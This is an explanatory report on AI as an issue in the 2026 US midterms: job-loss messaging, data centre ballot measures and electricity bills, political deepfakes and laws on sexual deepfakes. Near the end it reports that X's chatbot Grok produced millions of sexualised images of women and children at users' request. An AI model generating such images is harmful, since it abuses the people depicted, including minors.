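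During the midterm campaign, Democrats attacked technology companies mostly over issues other than job loss. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic advertisements mentioned technology companies' accountability. The most common theme linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and wants Democrats to credit their victory to attacks on them, but it has no obvious reason to understate how often Democrats mentioned jobs.

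Andrew Yang's 2020 campaign was an early warning that job loss might be a poor campaign theme. Antoniades and colleagues point out that he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination on technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. AI was much weaker then, so a similar candidate might do better now. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported five days before the midterms that Democrats were spending $4 million in four competitive House races to test whether anxiety about AI would move voters. Even if all four seats changed hands, it would be hard to tell whether the advertisements were responsible, because the party was gaining ground across the country.

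Candidates also had an easier promise to make about data centres than about lost jobs, because they could oppose a specific building before a council voted on it. No similar promise would bring back the insurance company's eight trainee jobs.

### Retraining, taxes and income support

Policymakers in Washington were looking for remedies well before the election. In June 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) described them considering whether the government should own part of the leading AI companies. Ownership could give the public a share of the profits from automation, but the government would then have a financial interest in the companies' growth and might be less willing to restrain them.

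Mamo suggested workforce training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but Mills reported that he acknowledged it would be hard to enforce such rules or to tell when automation had caused a job loss. Requiring employers to report layoffs would at least give voters and legislators evidence they now lack. The requirement would miss the trainees the insurance company never hired unless it also covered hiring, and employers could still attribute layoffs to a reorganisation.

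Retraining is the least controversial remedy. King's College London found that 53% of people in Britain supported a government guarantee of retraining for workers displaced by AI, and the same share supported funding it with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Employers were less supportive of the tax, and 43% opposed it. The New Republic reported that working-class Americans supported a similar combination in a poll for Working Families Power, a left-wing campaign group. Training does little to divide the parties because politicians can promise it to workers without requiring companies to slow down. The tax offers a clearer choice, but officials would have to decide whether a company had replaced a worker with AI or simply no longer needed one.

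Income support would help people who lose their jobs without requiring them to prove that AI was responsible. Jacobs's survey gives reason to doubt that payments alone would end the grievance, although he works partly for Google DeepMind, which also supported the survey and has an interest in how governments respond to automation. Only 26% of workers in the survey valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. A fifth would not leave even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, and that share was similar among low and high earners.

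None of these measures would by itself make AI models safer. A retraining guarantee, a tax on replacing workers and a duty to report layoffs all apply after a company has decided to use AI, whereas a frontier safety law applies to the model's developer. A model could pass every safety test and still be used to replace half of an office's staff. Chueri and Törnberg found that even in parliamentary debates about AI and work, calls for regulation most often concerned copyright and protection for creative industries (36.1%), followed by safeguards against job loss (27.2%).

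Some voters may want both kinds of law. Two-thirds of Britons told Opinium that AI companies should be closely regulated even if this slowed development, and the workers who watched AI do their tasks changed their views on regulation as well as on taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to combining the two. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. A moratorium could slow the development of more powerful models by limiting the computing power available to train them, but it would not require anyone to test companies' existing models.

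## Data centres and electricity bills

During the 2024 US presidential election, hardly any candidates talked about data centres. Tech Oversight found only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024 that mentioned the big technology companies. Few people had heard of data centres, according to *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026). By September 2026, more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centres, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*.

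Levy reported that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026. Developers looking for large plots had moved farther into the countryside, so data centres became an issue in farming and ranching areas as well as suburbs.

### Georgia and Virginia in 2025

Georgians elect the five-member Public Service Commission, which approves the rates charged by Georgia Power, the state's main electricity company. In November 2025 two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, each won about 60% of the vote and unseated Republicans on what had been an all-Republican commission. The commission had approved several increases in household bills since 2023, and Georgia Power wanted to build a large amount of new generating capacity, mostly to supply data centres.

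Much of the earlier increase in Georgians' bills paid for fuel and for two nuclear reactors that the company had finished years late, and data centres were not the main cause. Turnout also favoured Democrats, because many voters had come out to choose mayors in Atlanta and other Democratic cities. The result is good evidence that voters will punish a regulator over bills, but weaker evidence that they blamed data centres.

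Virginia has more data centres than any other state. On the same day, Democrats there went from 51 to 64 seats in the 100-seat House of Delegates. One of the new members, John McAuliff, beat a Republican incumbent in the north of the state after campaigning largely against data centres. But Democrats also gained seats far from any data centre, in a year when the Trump administration had cut many Virginians' federal jobs. Fortune reported the next day that data centres seemed to have resonated as an issue where companies planned major facilities and electricity rates had risen, though no exit poll had included a question about them.

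### Texas, Ohio and Georgia in 2026

A year later, Democrats who promised to restrict data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes their pledges. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on construction and an end to subsidies and tax breaks for large developers. In Ohio, Amy Acton proposed to halt new data centres unless developers paid all their utility costs, used union labour and met environmental standards. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms promised a pause while the state studied the effects on bills, communities and the environment.

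Hinojosa's opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, originally supported the industry. In June 2026 he told regulators to make data centres pay for the energy infrastructure they use. In August he stopped approving new connections to the grid during an audit, and later paused new permits. Hinojosa dismissed this as an "election year stunt". By November both candidates wanted restrictions, so on this issue Texans had to decide how far the restrictions should go and which candidate to believe.

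The candidate with the tougher position on data centres lost Pennsylvania's race for governor. The Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had promoted a $20 billion Amazon project in 2025, according to *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026). In August 2026 he announced binding standards on electricity costs, water use and transparency. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, promised a statewide moratorium and called him the country's biggest data centre "cheerleader". Shapiro already had a comfortable lead and was running in a good year for his party, so Garrity's pledge may have helped her a little, but not nearly enough to win.

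Democrats won so widely that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one issue. Three days after the election, Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, counted 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats for the party, more than in the earliest tallies. Democrats also gained the governorships of Nevada and Iowa. Clayton Tucker, the newly elected Texas agriculture commissioner, said his pledge to fight data centres had been critical because ranchers everywhere feared for their water (Altoona Mirror, *AI data centers took beating in midterm elections*, 2026). He may be right, but winning candidates tend to credit their own message, and other Texas Democrats won without being able to promise ranchers anything about water.

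### Cognetti against Bresnahan

The House race in Pennsylvania's 8th district, around Scranton and Wilkes-Barre, shows how a candidate could campaign on the issue. Paige Cognetti, the Democratic mayor of Scranton, challenged Rob Bresnahan, a first-term Republican with Trump's endorsement. Garekar describes an advertisement in which Cognetti said that big companies had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up", and that data centres were next.

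The message drew on local history. Pennsylvania lost steel, clothing and furniture factories in the 1980s and 1990s, and unemployment in some areas came close to 20%. Voters who remembered that had reason to distrust a company promising prosperity, even if they had no view on AI. Cognetti could also point to developers' proposals for several data centre campuses in Archbald, a small borough near Scranton.

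Bresnahan lost the seat, which he had won by less than two points in 2024. A modest national swing was enough to defeat him, and Democrats had also attacked him for trading company shares while in Congress. Three other Pennsylvania Republicans, Brian Fitzpatrick, Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry, lost that night, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Cognetti's victory would be better evidence about data centres if she had gained more votes around Archbald than in similar towns with no proposed data centre.

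Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were "boosters". To tell whether supporting AI hurt them, we also need the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If that was also about 87%, Republicans who supported AI were no more likely to lose than the others.

### The local ballot measures

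Voters gave a much clearer verdict on data centres when they voted on that issue alone. The first such vote was in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a large data centre was already under way. Residents voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote before the city creates certain large tax districts, which help to finance development. Campaigners saw the result as a model for other towns, according to Katzenberger (2026), *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban on data centres, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

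Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five measures in four states in early April. Some campaigners turned to local ballots after failing at a higher level of government. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, linked this trend to Maine Governor Janet Mills's veto of a statewide moratorium. Maine towns then voted on their own moratoriums.

By Ballotpedia's count, the side opposed to development won 40 of the 41 local data centre measures on the ballot on 3 November. Mills reports that voters passed 27 measures restricting data centres or expressing opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have permitted or supported building. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required extra review of large projects.

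Lundry, who built a tracker of his own, counted 46 wins out of 47. He also found 13 defeats for proposals to allow data centres, so the two counts differ only in how many restrictions they include. His tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), covers rules that local people wrote to stop a data centre even if the text does not mention one, which may explain the extra six. His results by type of measure are more informative than the total:

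| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on allowing data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power demand | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

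Opponents of data centres won easily when people voted on a building they could picture, but only narrowly when they voted on a procedure. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, zoning passed with just 53% of the vote, even though adopting it was the only way for residents to get a say over a data centre planned at an old power plant.

Voters cast only about 260,000 votes across Lundry's 47 contests, while more than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms. The places were also not typical, because most measures reached the ballot where people had organised against a project. Still, the restrictive side won 73% of the votes, close to the level of opposition in national polls.

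### Opposition in both parties

In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Later polls also found majorities opposed. The party figures below come from Lundry for CBS News's exit poll, Talking Points Memo for the University of Massachusetts poll, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) for the CNBC poll.

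| Poll, 2026 | Everyone opposed | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, adults, March | 71% | – | – | – |
| University of Massachusetts, adults, August | 65% | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| CNBC, voters, October | 63% | 80% | – | – |
| CBS News exit poll, November | 76% | 87% | 78% | 62% |

A dash means the source gives no comparable figure. CNBC's total is lower partly because about a quarter of voters neither supported nor opposed a data centre within ten miles of home. Most Republicans were opposed in both polls that give a figure for them.

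Public opposition to data centres grew quickly. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. Six months later, only 27% favoured one in Gallup's survey. The two polls used different wording, which may explain part of the drop. However, *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) also reported that opposition rose among voters of every political leaning between January and July 2026.

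### Why this grievance reached the ballot

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Residents needed 1,122 signatures to force a vote and filed 1,529. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November voters still overturned all four rezonings, with about 80% of the vote.

Those residents could see the land, knew who had approved the project, and had a decision to reverse, all of which people who fear for their jobs usually lack. Electricity bills are also a monthly reminder of data centres, even for people who live far from one. Lundry reports that 76% of Texas voters in a University of Houston survey expected a new local data centre to raise their bills.

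According to Levy, the issue also united conservative ranchers and farmers with left-leaning environmental groups over drought, pollution and the loss of farmland. They could vote the same way on a ballot measure without supporting the same party.

The same anger had less effect where residents did not get to vote. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. Officials in Mason, Michigan, responded to a petition by repealing their data centre ordinance before residents could vote on it.

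Local governments have good reasons to want data centres. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) reports that Ted Neitzke, the mayor of Port Washington, said he worried more about what would happen to the high school and roads without development. An official in Coweta, Oklahoma, expected the local schools to gain most from the projects there. But residents can picture a 200-acre building more easily than a future school budget, and states often give away part of the revenue. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres has reached about $1.9 billion, and the state Senate has proposed ending it.

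### Do data centres raise household bills?

The Washington Examiner reported that American electricity prices rose 6.1% in the year to April 2026, nearly twice as fast as prices in general. That adds about $9 to a monthly bill of $150. The increase alone does not show that data centres were responsible, because utilities were also paying more for fuel, replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage.

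A data centre can even lower its neighbours' bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of F a year, which it recovers from N households. A data centre adds costs of C, for new power lines and plants, and pays P towards the total. Each household then pays:

(F + C − P) / N

In an invented example, 100,000 households share costs of $150 million a year before a data centre arrives, so each pays $1,500. If the data centre adds $40 million in costs and pays $50 million, each household's charge falls to $1,400. If it pays only $25 million, the charge rises to $1,650. Much of the political argument is about whether data centres pay more than the costs they add, which regulators decide when they set rates for large customers.

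Past evidence is more favourable to the industry than voters' opinions are. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales. But for most of that period, the rush to build data centres for AI had not begun and the grid had more spare capacity.

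Scarcity can also raise bills, which the formula leaves out. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The price in its auction for the year from June 2025 was about $270 per megawatt-day, up from $29 the year before. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion total cost. If the region's roughly 26 million households paid a third of that $9.3 billion, each would pay about $10 a month. This is a rough estimate, and it counts data centres that developers may never build.

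Virginia's legislative research agency, JLARC, found in December 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of existing costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

The complaint is therefore well founded in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Virginia, which belong to PJM. It explains past increases less well in Georgia, which is outside PJM. Technology companies have signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" with the Trump administration to secure and pay for their own power, but this only partly answers the complaint. If they build new plants, the extra supply could hold prices down, but if they buy power from existing plants, everyone else must compete for what is left.

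### Did the advertisements work?

Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse, according to the analysis quoted in Reason. Campaign staff from both parties had already told the New York Post before the election that attacks on data centres were performing poorly, and some candidates had begun to drop the subject.

Plenty of evidence supports Britschgi's explanation that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. Abbott and Garrity had both moved towards restrictions, and Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, promised to protect families from data centres that raise utility rates. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that the advertising firm AdImpact could not identify any commercial that made an openly positive case for data centres.

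The explanation works less well for Congress, where the parties remained far apart. Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 in Newsweek's ratings on data centres, which run from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". A memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck. Attacks over data centres should have been more likely to work in this race than in any other.

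Brown won by about five points after losing his 2024 Senate race by just under four, improving his margin by almost nine points. Nationally, Republicans won the House vote by 2.6 points in 2024, and Emerson's poll had Democrats 11 points ahead before the midterms, a change of more than 13 points. Brown seems to have gained less than his party did. However, he had fewer voters to win back because he had run well ahead of other Ohio Democrats in 2024, and a poll is an imperfect substitute for the national result.

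There is also some evidence that the advertisements ran in harder seats. Otterbein and Thompson reported that over half of the $173 million that campaigns and outside groups spent on data centre advertisements in the general election went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. These are competitive states, and a Democrat in a close race usually gets a lower share of the vote than one in a safe seat.

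Suppose Democrats who ran the advertisements rose from 44% to 50%, while those who didn't run them rose from 52% to 58%. The first group would finish eight points behind the second, even though both gained six points. A fair comparison would use the change in each candidate's vote and allow for the strength of the opponent. Until somebody publishes one, the analysis in Reason is weak evidence that the advertisements backfired, but a reasonable warning against assuming that they won many votes. The Democrats' 21-point polling advantage on data centres, reported by NJTODAY.NEWS, does not settle whether the advertisements helped.

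### The building or the technology?

Many opponents of data centres seem to object mainly to having the building nearby. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which people in New Jersey split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Their views on AI would be the same in all three cases, so distance probably explains the difference.

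CNBC's October poll had similar results. Nearly 55% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Yet only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

People's reasons are also mostly practical, though bills do not always come first. In a Gallup survey in April, at least half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water, energy and farmland, and about 20% mentioned utility bills or the cost of living. In TrueDot's October survey, higher bills came first at 23%, followed by strain on the grid and harms from AI itself, both at 15%. Environmental worry may be growing in both parties, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Lundry plausibly describes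 the backlash as a protest about bills, but he gives too little weight to water and land.

Focus groups suggest that voters also dislike data centres for less practical reasons. Mills reports that Buchanan, the Republican pollster, heard participants call them "soulless" places where nobody works, and that some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Explaining that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation persuaded few participants, because those services already worked. Mamo, the Democratic adviser, thought voters were angrier about losing control over a changing world than about any one use of AI.

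Gallup's comparison with nuclear power gives some support to this reading. 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data centre, even though a nuclear plant is also large and carries risks that a data centre does not. But a nuclear plant supplies electricity and employs many people, so the gap may not come from dislike of AI. Researchers could test this by describing a building to some people as an AI data centre and to others as a refrigerated warehouse with the same noise, water use and power demand. Any difference in opposition would then come from the building's use.

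Voters' reasons for opposing data centres affect what a politician has to do to satisfy them. Someone who objects to noise and bills may be content if the company builds 50 miles away and pays for its own power. That won't satisfy someone who distrusts AI, since the company can train the same model there. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than cited the facilities themselves. A public hearing might satisfy some of those people, whatever the decision.

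### Planning disputes in Britain

British opponents of data centres also have a visible site and a named company to complain about, but they have less power to stop the project. In England, a developer applies to the local council for permission. If the council refuses, the developer can appeal to a national planning inspector, and a minister can take over the decision. Residents cannot force a binding referendum to overturn the decision.

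Three Rivers District Council in Hertfordshire refused permission for a data centre on protected green belt land near Abbots Langley. Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved it on appeal in May 2025. The Labour government had already classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, and has since moved to let developers of large ones seek consent nationally instead of from the council. American states can also override towns, but in 2026 several governors were competing to restrict data centres while British ministers were trying to speed up their development.

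A British household also has less reason to connect its electricity bill with a local data centre. The regulator Ofgem caps the rates that most suppliers charge, and the wholesale price of power is the same across Great Britain and depends heavily on the price of gas. If data centres push the wholesale price up, a family in Cornwall pays for it as much as one living near the Abbots Langley site.

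Disputes have therefore centred on green belt land, water and the capacity of the local grid. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders that some new developments in west London might wait until 2035 for an electricity connection, partly because data centres had reserved so much of the supply. Such delays affect housing, which already matters to many British voters, and a party could campaign on them without mentioning AI. Councillors who share this concern must still give valid planning reasons for refusing a data centre, and they risk paying the developer's legal costs if an inspector decides they acted unreasonably. A resident who wants to punish a minister for overruling the council has to wait for a general election and weigh that decision against the rest of the government's record.

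## Deepfakes and harm to children

Opponents of data centres mostly had to win town by town, but people angry about sexual deepfakes got a national law before most of those campaigns had begun. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House of Representatives passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it in May.

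The size of that majority helps explain why the issue decides few elections. It is a valence issue, so a candidate can rarely accuse an opponent of being on the wrong side. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the bill together, so neither party could easily claim it as its own.

The campaign for the law also had identifiable victims. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her Texas school used AI to turn ordinary photos of her and her friends into nudes and shared them. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after Cruz's office intervened.

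Large technology companies had little reason to fight the bill because their own rules already banned such images, and Meta and Snap supported it. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected only to the removal process, which they thought people would abuse to take down lawful material.

Deepfakes of politicians are harder to legislate against, partly because some of the people who would have to restrict them also use them.

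### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Britain

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with a journalist. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that it spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. The fake was hard to debunk because media outlets and politicians are supposed to stay silent for the last 48 hours of a Slovak campaign. *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (Schneier, 2023) notes that Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only video. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

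Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake, partly because exit polls had shown Šimečka ahead. But people answer exit polls after voting, so the recording can't explain the gap between those polls and the count. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point instead to Fico's distrustful supporters, who were less willing to talk to pollsters.

The size of Fico's lead is also a reason for doubt. His party finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so erasing that lead would have required roughly 74,000 people to switch from Fico to Šimečka. That would be most or all of the "tens of thousands" who heard the recording. More people may have heard it on private messaging apps, where nobody can count them, and prominent politicians shared it too. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the fake brought disenchanted voters to the polls,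 but describes its analysis as speculative. De Nadal and Jančárik give more weight to older conditions, such as sympathy for Russia and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted.

In the best-known American case, thousands of voters received an automated call in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call and later said he wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. Biden won the primary easily even though he was a write-in candidate.

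The call may still have kept some people from voting, but its clearest effect was on regulation. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. But in June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

During Britain's July 2024 general election campaign, a doctored clip made Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, appear to insult his colleague Diane Abbott on television. He kept his seat by only 528 votes, so even a small effect could have mattered. The engineering body IET reported that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes across the whole campaign. They found 11 in the French and European Parliament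 elections combined.

The Alan Turing Institute told Parliament that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI fakes meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. False statements by politicians and influencers were far more common, and people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with the message. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) describes a similar pattern, with most fakes reaching small audiences. Realistic fakes were rare but drew more engagement than most other political fakes, so one convincing fake at the right moment could matter more than hundreds of crude ones.

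### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

In the earlier cases, the fakes came from a consultant or from people who hid their identity. In 2026, American campaigns made them openly and paid to broadcast them. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or altered with AI, on which sponsors had spent about $20 million. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) put the totals at 164 advertisements and just under $80 million by 4 September. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) put them at 220 advertisements and $137 million by 11 October.

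After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements. Spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 elections was about $50,000. These totals are probably too low, since researchers can miss AI in an advertisement that doesn't disclose it. Even so, $187 million is less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact projected for political advertising in the whole cycle.

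Many of these advertisements were obviously fictional. One for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, showed the Tooth Fairy running out of cash. Others put real people in scenes that never happened. In Michigan, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate its advertising with candidates) showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a card reading "Death to America". In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity's campaign showed an AI-generated Josh Shapiro boasting about fast-tracking data centres after taking money from their backers.

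James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was the most frequent target. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video that appeared to show him reading out his old social media posts and approving of them. He had written the posts, but he never recorded the video or made the approving remarks, Reuters (2026) reported. An advertisement by his opponent, Ken Paxton, later showed Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Paxton had also used AI against Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, with a video of Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

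Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). Shapiro won too. Neither result shows much about the advertisements' effect, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and both candidates might have won by more without the advertisements. Researchers could learn more by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different amounts of the same advertising.

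Experiments suggest that such videos can damage a politician. PsyPost describes a study of more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake, so labelling a video as fake would give its target only limited protection. *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, a report by the broadcaster KSL, covers a Utah Valley University study that found fakes about as persuasive as genuine material. If that is right, a deepfake is no more powerful than an ordinary attack advertisement, but it lets the campaign choose what the opponent says.

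Democrats hoped that voters would punish the sponsors. Talarico responded with an ad in which he walked among television sets showing the fakes, and he labelled another ad "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). A 2024 experiment gives this strategy some support. *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* (Engadget) reports that about a thousand people watched ads for fictional candidates, and an AI label made them think less of the candidate who ran the ad. In attack ads, the label hurt the sponsor more than the target.

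Real parties may escape that penalty. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) found in three studies of more than 7,600 Americans that people strongly disliked deceptive uses of AI but did not rate a party significantly lower for them. Participants probably had settled opinions of the Democrats and Republicans, which they could not have had of fictional candidates. The deceptive uses did increase support for stricter regulation of AI and for banning its development. A Republican deepfake may therefore lose the party few votes but still make voters more willing to restrain the AI industry.

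### The fear of fakes

Public fear of political deepfakes has far exceeded the evidence that they change election results. Before the 2024 British election, 42% of people surveyed by Onfido, a company that sells identity checks, expected deepfakes to influence the outcome (UKTN, 2024). In March 2026, a Marist University poll found that 85% of Americans expected AI-generated content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, published by FiftyPlusOne. The Marist statement is easier to agree with, because AI content can spread misinformation without changing anyone's vote.

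Fear of deepfakes can itself do harm. Experts told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that voters might begin to doubt real material. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then call it a fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Frequent warnings about deepfakes may add to the problem. A regulator who wants to protect elections therefore has to worry about voters dismissing real material as well as believing fakes.

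Fear of political deepfakes led states to pass laws before anyone had shown that a deepfake had changed an American election result. PolitiFact counted 16 states that legislated on AI in elections around 2024. Solender reported that by October 2026, four states prohibited some political deepfakes and 27 more required disclosure, but no federal law dealt with them.

### Why the election laws are weak

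Most of these laws leave large gaps. A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake meant to hurt a candidate, but only within 30 days of an election, KEYT reported. The Republican committee's video of Talarico came out in March, more than seven months before the November election. Minnesota's ban covers 90 days, according to CNN, and the social media company X has sued to overturn it.

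Disclosure rules are milder, and campaigns have good reason to avoid a label that might make viewers distrust them. The Wesleyan researchers found that 69% of the AI advertisements they had identified by September carried no disclaimer. Some of those ran in states that don't require one, such as Georgia. The policy researcher Scott Brennen told NPR that people typically don't notice disclaimers anyway (Jackson, 2026). He would rather lawmakers target deception itself, whether a campaign uses AI, Photoshop or an actor.

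Courts have been the other obstacle. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. California responded with two laws. One let people sue over materially deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to block or label it. Kohls challenged both, and X joined the case against the second.

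In August 2025 federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He held that the rule for platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. He also held that the law on deceptive content violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech based on its content when the state could protect elections in less restrictive ways, such as answering false claims. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, a satirical website.

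A legislator who wants a deepfake law that will survive a court challenge has a better chance starting with sexual images of real people than with political deepfakes. American courts give political speech their strongest protection, and satire and deceit can look very similar. Sexual images raise fewer of these difficulties.

### Sexual deepfakes

Many of the victims and makers of sexual deepfakes are schoolchildren. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. One in eight knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and about one in 17 had been targeted themselves. Parents may therefore hear about the harm from their child's school, whereas few have met a victim of a political deepfake.

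Under the Take It Down Act, people who knowingly publish intimate images without consent face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share sexual deepfakes, and a second law, passed in June 2025, made it an offence to create them or ask someone else to. The second offence was not yet in force around New Year 2026, when users of X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The communications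 regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January, and ministers brought the new offence into force on 6 February, more than seven months after Parliament passed the law.

No general election was due, and no large group of voters had switched parties over Grok. But ministers already had a law they could activate and a company to blame that no party would defend. They also had reason to expect severe criticism if they waited, which fits Weaver's argument that politicians care most about avoiding blame.

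### Chatbots, parents and attorneys general

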